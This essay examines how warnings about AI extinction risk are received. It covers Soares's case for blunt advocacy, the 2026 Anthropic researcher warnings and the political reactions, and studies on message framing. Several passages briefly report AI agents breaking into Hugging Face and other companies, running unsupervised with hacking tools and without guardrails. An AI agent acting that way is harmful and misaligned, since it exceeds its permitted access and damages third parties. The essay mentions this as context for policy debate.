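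Soares's supplement quotes seven endorsers of the book, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, who served on the White House National Security Council. They call the danger serious, and some want guardrails or collective action, but none explicitly demands a halt. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, says he is sceptical that AI's current course will lead to extinction and recommends "prudent steps". The praise is therefore better evidence that people will listen to the extinction claim than that they will support a halt, and in the invented example the call for a halt was what reassured the legislator. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time of the essay none would endorse it publicly.

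The endorsements impressed the friend who had helped write SB 1047, "slightly breaking" the friend's model of where the Overton window was. The friend still doubted that the bill should have been bolder, because plain speech that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Another commenter's recollection supports this caution. While working on a report written mostly in 2023, the commenter met strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks). By 2025, whole government offices took the subject seriously.

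Commenters disagreed about why audiences had become more receptive. One attributed nearly all of the change to AI becoming visibly more capable. Soares thought blunt advocates were responsible for much of it and pointed out that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. If the first explanation is right, advocates can't make an audience receptive by being frank, and it might have made sense to speak softly until people had seen enough progress in AI to be persuaded.

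An audience may also dismiss an extreme claim before it hears the reasons. One reader compared Soares's advice to the tactics of climate activists who glue themselves to roads, which shows they are sincere but does not seem to have won much support for climate policy. A very radical demand can make the speaker look like a crank. The same reader saw nothing suspicious in supporting a weak measure while wanting a strong one, since a person can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still vote for solar subsidies. Soares objects to hiding the belief, but his advice leaves room for this kind of compromise. A speaker can tell a senator what he believes, offer to explain why, and work with the senator wherever their interests overlap.

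Geoffrey Miller took Soares's idea of fit further than Soares does. He argued in the same discussion that people who accuse the AI industry of endangering everybody's children, but won't call its leaders and developers evil, will seem not to mean it. Some commenters then discussed whether the organisers of the Holocaust were a useful comparison. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, found this abhorrent and wrote that radicals often hurt the causes they espouse. Soares says that by courage he means naming the problem plainly, and that this is compatible with politeness. Still, the quarrel shows that an advocate who tries to prove his sincerity by condemning AI developers may lose the people inside the companies whose signatures would count most.

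The hardest objection for Soares comes from people who fear extinction but think it less likely than he does. One commenter explained that if you put the chance at 25 per cent, a movement to stop AI would make many possible futures much worse. The commenter's example was left-wing Iranians who wanted to be rid of the Shah, who were right in a sense but could not control what replaced him. This commenter therefore couldn't honestly say that AI development "should stop" without specifying how. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a similar position. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 per cent and recommends many partial measures, technical and political, that would each help a bit. The first person to comment on MIRI's strategy put the chance of doom below 20 per cent and expected AI to be very good for people now alive, so for that person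 speaking plainly means arguing against a shutdown.

Soares replied that people who say 25 per cent and people who say 90 agree that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He argued that they should say that first and leave the percentages for later. Another participant added that many people with lower estimates would like development to stop if somebody could arrange it well, yet tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The commenter who had mentioned Iran accepted this and promised to say more often that he wished nobody were building such systems.

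The comparison with a bridge also supports Soares's argument, because engineers would close a bridge that had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. But closing a bridge means drivers take a detour, whereas halting AI would require an international agreement and a way to enforce it, and people can reasonably disagree about what governments would do with that power.

The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10 per cent. At that level of risk, many sincere people may want audits and reporting duties because they consider them proportionate. They would mislead the public if they demanded a shutdown to look sincere, and a listener who treats every mild request as a sign of self-interest will misjudge them.

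An executive who holds such a view can still give listeners a reason to believe him without demanding a halt. He could publish his own estimate of the danger, say which test results would make him stop, and let an outside examiner block his company's next model if it fails. These measures are proportionate to a 10 per cent risk, and they could cost his company a great deal.

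## What happened when Anthropic researchers said it plainly

In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers said in public roughly what Soares had wanted people in AI to say. On the evening of the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text), announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evidently expecting the usual suspicion, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, a habit Soares had complained about too.

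Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon that evening and stayed in his job. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". TheWrap reported that he also said present models posed little risk and that he feared the superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company, added in a personal capacity that the more senior employees tended to be more worried.

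Only Coxon paired his warning with a request. Two newspapers printed translations of his post, Yeniçağ in Turkish (*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*) and Dalmacija Danas in Croatian (*Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*), and the translations match on the following points. Coxon was hopeful that American companies could agree on how fast to advance, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made such a deal easier to reach. He said that preventing a worldwide race might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Soares recommends making demands that match the danger, and Coxon came close to doing so, although he said only that a ban might be necessary.

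Coxon had less to gain from hype than most people in his position. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and those could rise too if frightening talk attracts investors, but he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

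He also praised the company he was leaving. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety. His praise may have been accurate, but it would also help a company about to sell shares to the public, even coming from someone who thinks it should slow down.

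### Alarm, marketing or ideology

Many people took the posts as sincere alarm. Journalists at Axios wrote that they had spent months talking with dozens of people inside the companies, who had sounded increasingly frightened, and that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously. They admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The months of private conversations don't show whether the employees are right, but they are decent evidence of sincerity, because it would be hard to get dozens of employees to keep up an act for that long.

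Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that Hubinger's post was widely described as either a terrible mistake by a de facto company spokesman or a calculated use of fear to promote Anthropic. Much of the suspicion that it was marketing came from the timing. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

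Anthropic's approaching stock market listing fits both the theory that Hubinger's post was a planned advertisement and the theory that it was a blunder. Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before they go public. That makes it an awkward time for a senior employee to admit that the company has no plan for controlling its most ambitious product. It is also unclear whether investors welcomed such talk. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that shares fell on 14 September on the prospect of a slower AI build-out, after Amodei had called for one. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in other companies' shares, and Anthropic's were not yet on the market. An internal message approving Hubinger's post as publicity would show that it was planned, but no critic has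 produced one.

Critics mostly accused Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and asked for nothing, of marketing, and Coxon, who left and asked for a slowdown, of belonging to an organised campaign. Soares would expect the accusation against Hubinger, since he thinks people look for a hidden motive when someone's conduct doesn't fit the danger they describe. But critics suspected Coxon even though he had left, and two people are too few to establish a pattern.

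In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport took the researchers at their word and was furious. Newport is a computer scientist without ties to the AI companies. He thinks that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, including their leaders, hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He argues that they say frightening things because they believe them, and that this is why they shouldn't be trusted with the work.

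Newport rejects the forecast itself. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents with few problems. The agents that broke into other companies in the summer had hacking tools, models without their usual guardrails, and few checks on their actions, and they sometimes ran unsupervised for days. He wants companies to stop building agents of that kind and claims, without giving figures, that this would barely reduce their expected revenue.

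Newport guessed in his first essay that Hubinger was talking about these agents, but Hubinger's remark about present models suggests otherwise. Newport addressed the real disagreement in his follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models will not be enough. He dismissed the idea that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, and one reader replied that models which had scored below 2 per cent on a hard reasoning test early in 2026 had made enormous progress on it by September. Newport is more convincing when he says that reckless experiments can do great damage without superintelligence, and he expects "more cyber mayhem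 than catastrophic risk".

Newport's reaction complicates Soares's theory. Newport thought the pressure of a share listing might have contributed to OpenAI's recklessness over Hugging Face, but that belief in superintelligence explained more of the companies' behaviour. So he mostly stopped accusing them of acting for profit and accused them of fanaticism instead. He also approved of a boycott that Gary Marcus had called for and suggested that Congress should act next. Soares could count that as a success of sorts, since Newport ended up wanting to restrain the companies even though he did not accept that they might kill everyone.

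Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned Coxon's claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, so he has a financial interest too.

### Sacks's case for an organised campaign

On the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, David Sacks argued that Coxon's resignation was an orchestrated operation. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) gives his argument in French translation. Sacks said that Coxon's account had been practically empty before the post, yet the post reached a vast audience within a day. He said that three advocates, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, spread it in its first 15 minutes, and that all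 three groups had received money from Jaan Tallinn, who also helped lead Anthropic's first large funding round. He also argued that somebody must have briefed the Wall Street Journal in advance, because it published its article a few minutes before Coxon posted.

The last point is largely right. Gizmodo, which mocked Coxon's "media tour" and had no reason to protect him, reports that he gave the Journal an exclusive before he posted. The exact times are less certain. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter that supports Sacks, puts the Journal's article at 7:46 p.m. and Coxon's post at 8:04, but the newsletter's account is advocacy, and other coverage confirms only the order. Newspapers often agree to hold a story until an announcement, and Coxon's warning could be true even though he went to a reporter first.

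Coxon told the Hindustan Times' profiler that he had decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he wrote. The three advocates did not find the post by chance, and Sacks was right that an existing network helped it spread. That help explains the first 15 minutes better than the following day, when senators and millions of strangers took over.

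The claim about money is harder to check. Amuse on X says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body associated with Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. It also says AI Futures names the fund as a main source of its money. The article's evidence is weaker for Wildeford's group, the AI Policy Network, because the $1.635 million grant it lists went to the AI Policy Institute, and it doesn't explain how the two are related. The profile in the Hindustan Times confirms only that some of the groups' funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, partly through donations.

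Even if every sum is correct, the funding shows only that people who already shared a fear had the same donor. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. It also declines to rely on Sacks's boldest suggestion, that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. The operation would have been a strange way to enrich an Anthropic investor, since a former employee was publicly saying that the company was gambling with people's lives shortly before it sold shares.

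Sacks made a better objection when he said that Coxon brought no evidence. Coxon produced no data or internal report, and his complaint was mainly a prediction of what competition would make companies do. He partly agrees, rejecting the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he only repeated in public what researchers say to each other. His post is good evidence of what people at the companies think, but evidence on whether their fear is justified has to come from the models' behaviour and from research on controlling them.

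Sacks also thought that "the ultimate target is open source", meaning that rules prompted by the panic would shut out freely available models. This repeats the lock-in charge, and it doesn't fit well with what Coxon asked for, a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would stop Anthropic and OpenAI first, while developers behind them might still catch up, depending on how legislators wrote it.

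A few days later Sacks made a simpler complaint to CBS News, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He thought Amodei should either explain how Anthropic would make its AI safe or let someone else run the company. Like Soares, he was asking whether a person's conduct fits their stated fear. Coxon had passed that test by leaving, but Sacks still looked for another motive.

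### What followed in Washington

Members of Congress responded within a day. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Don Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade colleagues to regulate AI broadly and fast, and Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on the technology's "extraordinary dangers". Representative Ted Lieu asked Republicans to take up his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models.

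Most of these politicians needed little persuading. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Murphy had called for tougher rules the year before. Five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Coxon's post gave them testimony to support a bill they had already proposed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the bill on grounds unrelated to anyone's sincerity, calling it a "profound mistake" because China would carry on regardless.

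Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 push to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. He named no particular rule, and OpenAI's agents had alarmed Congress before Coxon wrote anything. Still, a prominent opponent of regulation heard the plain warning and did not call it a trick by large companies.

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September about AI causing human extinction, he said that he had no concerns about it and worried about losing to China. Four days later he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The Associated Press article on ABC News presents this as a reply to calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk for more government oversight, so he was not responding to Coxon alone. Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for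 regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". J.D. Vance was also puzzled that leading AI companies wanted rules, according to Reporter.gr's *Τραμπ*.

Economists who study regulatory capture have an answer to Trump's question, which is that a costly rule can help a company if it hurts competitors more. Sacks thought the rules would protect the leading companies from open models, whereas Trump thought they would ruin the companies asking for them. To explain why anybody would want that, Trump wrote, without offering evidence, that people who warn about AI and data centres would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests at heart (quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump's Silicon Valley allies were already calling the panic manufactured, and that Sacks and his co-hosts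 had suggested a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

By early October the most visible federal result was the voluntary accord between Trump and six companies. The November midterm elections will not clearly show what effect the warnings had either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI had become a central issue because of data centres, electricity bills and jobs, so a candidate could win on AI without Coxon having influenced the result.

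### Why the case is a weak test of plain speech

Soares's theory failed here, since the accusations of marketing and capture didn't fade after the posts and Sacks's version grew more elaborate. But this case is weak evidence about plain speech in general. Coxon had just left the company that critics accused of profiting from fear, Hubinger still worked there, and the company was about to sell its shares. A critic who already believed in a scheme could interpret almost any statement by either of them as part of it.

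Too much else was also going on. Nolan's account and the other coverage allow a rough chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late August | Joe Benton leaves Anthropic's safety team for METR, an organisation that tests AI models |
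| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the race towards self-improving AI risky and favours binding rules |
| 8 September | OpenAI tells reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and a more powerful model in training; Coxon resigns that evening |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development |

Any of these could have made people more frightened or more suspicious. Plain speech was also not especially new that week. Hinton had for years put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Musk had gone as high as 20. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". None of these statements caused a comparable uproar. Blunter wording probably mattered less in September than the summer's break-ins, a resignation, and an employee publicly agreeing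 with the man who had just quit.

The size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon's post reduced suspicion of AI companies. Axios reported over 110 million views in one article and 142 million in another, and newspapers repeated these figures as a measure of the post's effect. A view means only that X displayed the post on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. People raised the count whether they shared the post in fear or to mock Coxon, and so did any of Sacks's listeners who went to look for signs of a plot. To measure a change in suspicion, somebody would have had to ask the same people before and after they read the post whether they thought AI companies were spreading fear for profit.

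The most informative warning about motives might come from the head of a large developer who asks for a limit that binds their own company first. The proposal would name a threshold and a date, let outsiders enforce the limit, and come in a year when the company had no share sale approaching and no recent accident to explain. A speaker with no job or shares in an AI company and no book or petition to promote would have less to gain, but an outsider's demand for a halt, like MIRI's, reveals little about motives.

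Even that would not show how critics would have treated the same executive if he had been vague or had asked for annual reports. An experimenter can test this by writing several versions of one warning, changing only how blunt the claim is or how much the proposal would burden the speaker, and assigning readers to them at random. Each reader would then say how much they trusted the speaker and who they thought would profit from the proposal. The listing, the break-ins and the election would be the same for every group.

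## Experiments on how the wording of AI risk messages changes minds

Researchers and advocacy groups have already run simpler tests, in which people read or hear a warning about AI and then answer questions. People at a Harvard book event raised their estimates of the danger after hearing Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a larger survey, Americans ranked extinction last among six themes that might get them to sign a petition. These results can both be right, because the researchers asked the two groups different questions.

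### What a message experiment can show

Suppose a group of people put the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent on average, read an alarming article, and then say 30 per cent. Some of the increase may come from being asked twice, because people think harder about the subject and a few guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A control group answers the same questions but reads nothing, or something unrelated. If its average rises from 20 to 24 per cent, the article accounts for six of the ten points.

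In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same message, so the groups differ at the start only by chance.

The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the experiment's design. Experimenters can ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how worried they are, whether they support a rule, or whether they would write to a senator. Hardly any experimenters check whether people actually write.

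### Warnings that raised estimates of the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports an April 2023 experiment with 350 Americans. The Observatory campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, so it would like media coverage to work. It gave each of seven groups of 50 people a different article or video about AI and extinction, and asked them the same questions before and after.

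The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose in every group, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which said plainly that everyone would die and called for a measure to match, a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. One of the smallest rises followed another Time article, by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory. However, the groups were small, the items differed in length, format and outlet, and there was no control group.

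Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. A Fox News video raised estimates by about 8 percentage points but produced the smallest rise in concern. Barten and Yampolskiy's article raised estimates by only about 4 percentage points but raised concern by 1.3 points. With 50 people in each group, chance could explain much of this difference, but the results are a first hint that people's estimates of a danger can change separately from their worry about it.

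Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The Existential Risk Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as references to AI, but not "technology". Before seeing any material, 12.3 per cent of the April participants mentioned AI, compared with 6.9 per cent in a round the previous December. Afterwards, the share who added AI or moved it up their list ranged from about 30 to 52 per cent across the groups. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because somebody who has just read about AI will probably think of it when asked again.

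The best-known figures come from the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 attendees who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

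Kestin and Soares borrowed AI Impacts' question about extinction or a permanent loss of human power, but told people to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded". That assumption may have raised the estimates, as they acknowledge, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers.

Participants chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. With ranges this wide, the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move to the next range. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one.

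People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more often. Of the 15 who had previously heard or read "a little" about the argument, nine raised their estimates (the 60 per cent of newcomers in the paper's headline result) and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models trained on human writing will understand human goals. The experts may instead have heard Soares's case before, but two people are too few to tell.

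The event had less room to change people's priorities, because 93 per cent agreed with the May 2023 extinction statement before it began. Afterwards 96 per cent did, a difference of two or three people. But the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent, so the talk seems to have strengthened a view that most of the audience already held.

Kestin and Soares admit that people who choose to attend such talks are unusual, and that some may have felt pressure to report more alarm. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have disliked the talk. Soares also had a large stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and leads MIRI. Kestin helped present the event he was studying. Nobody heard a milder version of the talk, so the surveys can't show whether bluntness helped.

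Another piece of advocacy, *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives weaker evidence than asking the same question before and after, because people can easily give the answer the researcher seems to want. The article argues for more outreach, so its author had reason to welcome these numbers. More people said they were "much more supportive" of regulation (32 per cent) than "much more concerned" (21 per cent), so even here support for regulation and fear did not match exactly.

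### Reading assigned at random

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the criticism that describing an AI model as if it thinks or decides misleads readers. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and gave them seven or eight pages to read. They then analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a comprehension test.

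In a framing experiment by Hou and colleagues, four groups read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that did or did not make the systems sound human. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. One of those 12 was how much responsibility people assigned to developers for harm, so there was no sign, after a single reading, of the shift in blame from developers to machines that "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about.

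Hou and colleagues had a fifth group of 97 people read what they called the "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this group to check that one reading session could change opinions at all.

Afterwards, these participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A large factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but gives little indication of how much. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to the extinction warnings, that humans might lose control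 of AI.

The Doomsday result also compares the group only with its own earlier answers. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions made testing sound less effective, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The other four groups answered the same questions, so comparing their changes with the Doomsday group's would be a better test. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing because it depends on a single question.

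Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words, and they used more language that made the chatbot sound human after the Doomsday packet. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671 and elsewhere describe a larger one, 2.893, as weak. The researchers work at universities, had public funding, and have no obvious stake in whether extinction warnings succeed.

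Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something similar on people who work in AI. Field emailed 1,090 of them and got 111 responses. Each participant was given one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises fears about controlling AI;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies;
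- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which served as the control because it doesn't mention extinction.

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large difference. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some disliked arguments that extend a trend on a graph into the future, and one wrote that by that logic he would be rich from the stock market.

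Field concludes that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. The survey found a weak correlation between the two. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Experts' opinions barely changed after Field gave them a passage to read, though a passage that takes under five minutes can teach only a little of the research. Field did the survey during an AI safety fellowship, which also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

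### Which messages people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They think the danger of extinction is real and want public pressure for rules that would reduce it, so they had no reason to belittle it. But they had a strategy to defend, and they present their message test as validation of an argument they had already made.

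A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages written for the study. The messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, judged by what would make them take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. The answers were weighted by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

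Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

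The researchers attribute the result to people's tendencies to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect them personally. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. The explanation about death fits their data poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality. People may be put off less by the thought of mass death than by a cause they can't picture.

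A ranking also can't show how well any message works. One theme has to come last even if all six would lead thousands of people to sign petitions, or if none would. The researchers did not measure whether a message changed anyone's beliefs or ask people to sign a real petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most popular theme might produce few letters to Congress.

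Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the extinction statement and rose in August 2025, when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots. They concede that search data is a limited guide to whether people will keep up political pressure.

They hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that also guard against catastrophe. They warn that the anger could instead lead only to something like age limits for chatbots. Soares thinks listeners notice when people talk about one harm but worry more about another. The survey can't show whether he is right, because respondents judged short messages and did not know that the people behind them were more worried about extinction.

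### From believing in a risk to acting on it

An experiment on topics other than AI risk shows how much these outcomes can differ. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed. They tested it on cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 participants, and on attacks on satellites, with 894. Like an AI catastrophe, an attack on satellites is something most people have never experienced.

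Both experiments randomly assigned participants to write a personal story, read an expert-written story on the same subject, or use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In the science experiment, for instance, people wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured how close the issue felt and how much participants supported policies. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

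| Effect of writing a personal story | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close cuts to science funding felt | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| Support for science funding | +0.16 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| How close satellite attacks felt | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | +0.54 | +0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would put an average participant above about 70 per cent of the comparison group, and one of 0.16 above about 56 per cent. The personal stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but they strongly increased support for satellite security and had little effect on support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also used a longer set of policy questions in the satellite experiment, which may account for some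 of the difference. They designed the system they were testing, so an independent replication would be useful.

The extra support for science funding came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Newcomers at Harvard also changed their views the most, while self-described experts there and the AI professionals in Field's survey hardly changed theirs. Warnings probably have less effect on people who have already heard several.

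Priorities explain some of the gap between belief and action. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36 per cent of people who rejected the May 2023 statement said other priorities mattered more, often mentioning climate change. A person can give that answer without thinking that AI is safe. However, this was a survey rather than an experiment, and the reasons people give aren't always what moved them.

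A nurse might read Yudkowsky's essay and raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 to 15 per cent, but still spend her one free evening a week campaigning for more staff at her hospital, because she knows what to ask for and whom to ask. The essay would count as a success in a study like the Observatory's but as a failure in a study of political action. A message about AI replacing nurses might get her to a meeting without changing her estimate of any risk.

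Message length and audience also matter. The Harvard audience chose to spend an hour on an argument and its objections. Trippenbach's respondents saw brief messages, and a brief claim that AI could end humanity gives a newcomer little reason to believe it. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, longer articles tended to make more people think of AI as an extinction risk, with some exceptions.

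| Outcome | Results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Existential Risk Observatory: up 4 to 11 points; Kestin and Soares: average up about 6 points | No control group |
| Concern, or opinion of AI | Existential Risk Observatory: concern up 0.7 to 1.5 out of 10; Hou and colleagues: dimmer view of AI's effect on society; Field: no significant change | The first two only compare people with their own earlier answers; Field's groups were very small |
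| Global priority | Kestin and Soares: agreement up from 93 to 96 per cent | Nearly everyone agreed beforehand |
| Support for policy | *Effective AI Outreach*: 80 per cent said they were more supportive; Ashkinaze and colleagues: strong for satellites, weak for science | Self-reported change in the first; no AI risk in the second |
| Message most likely to prompt action | Trippenbach and colleagues: jobs first, extinction last | Messages compared only with one another |
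| Action taken | Not measured | |

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had random assignment and a control group, remain the best evidence that extinction messages can change what people believe about AI, but they do not show whether anyone would act. To test the explanation given here, a researcher would have to show people a message about either extinction or jobs, measure their estimates of the danger, and then offer all of them a real petition to sign.

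### Suspicion of the speaker's motive

None of the researchers in these studies report asking whether people suspected the speaker of warning them for profit, though Soares's argument for plain statements depends on the answer.

The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to measuring whether participants suspected the speaker's motives, by asking whether they trusted the outlet. More than 80 per cent had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox News groups. More trusted outlets tended to produce larger gains in awareness. But a reader can trust Time to quote Sam Altman correctly and still think that Altman has a commercial motive. Field asked about the argument itself, specifically whether the reading was plausible and convincing.

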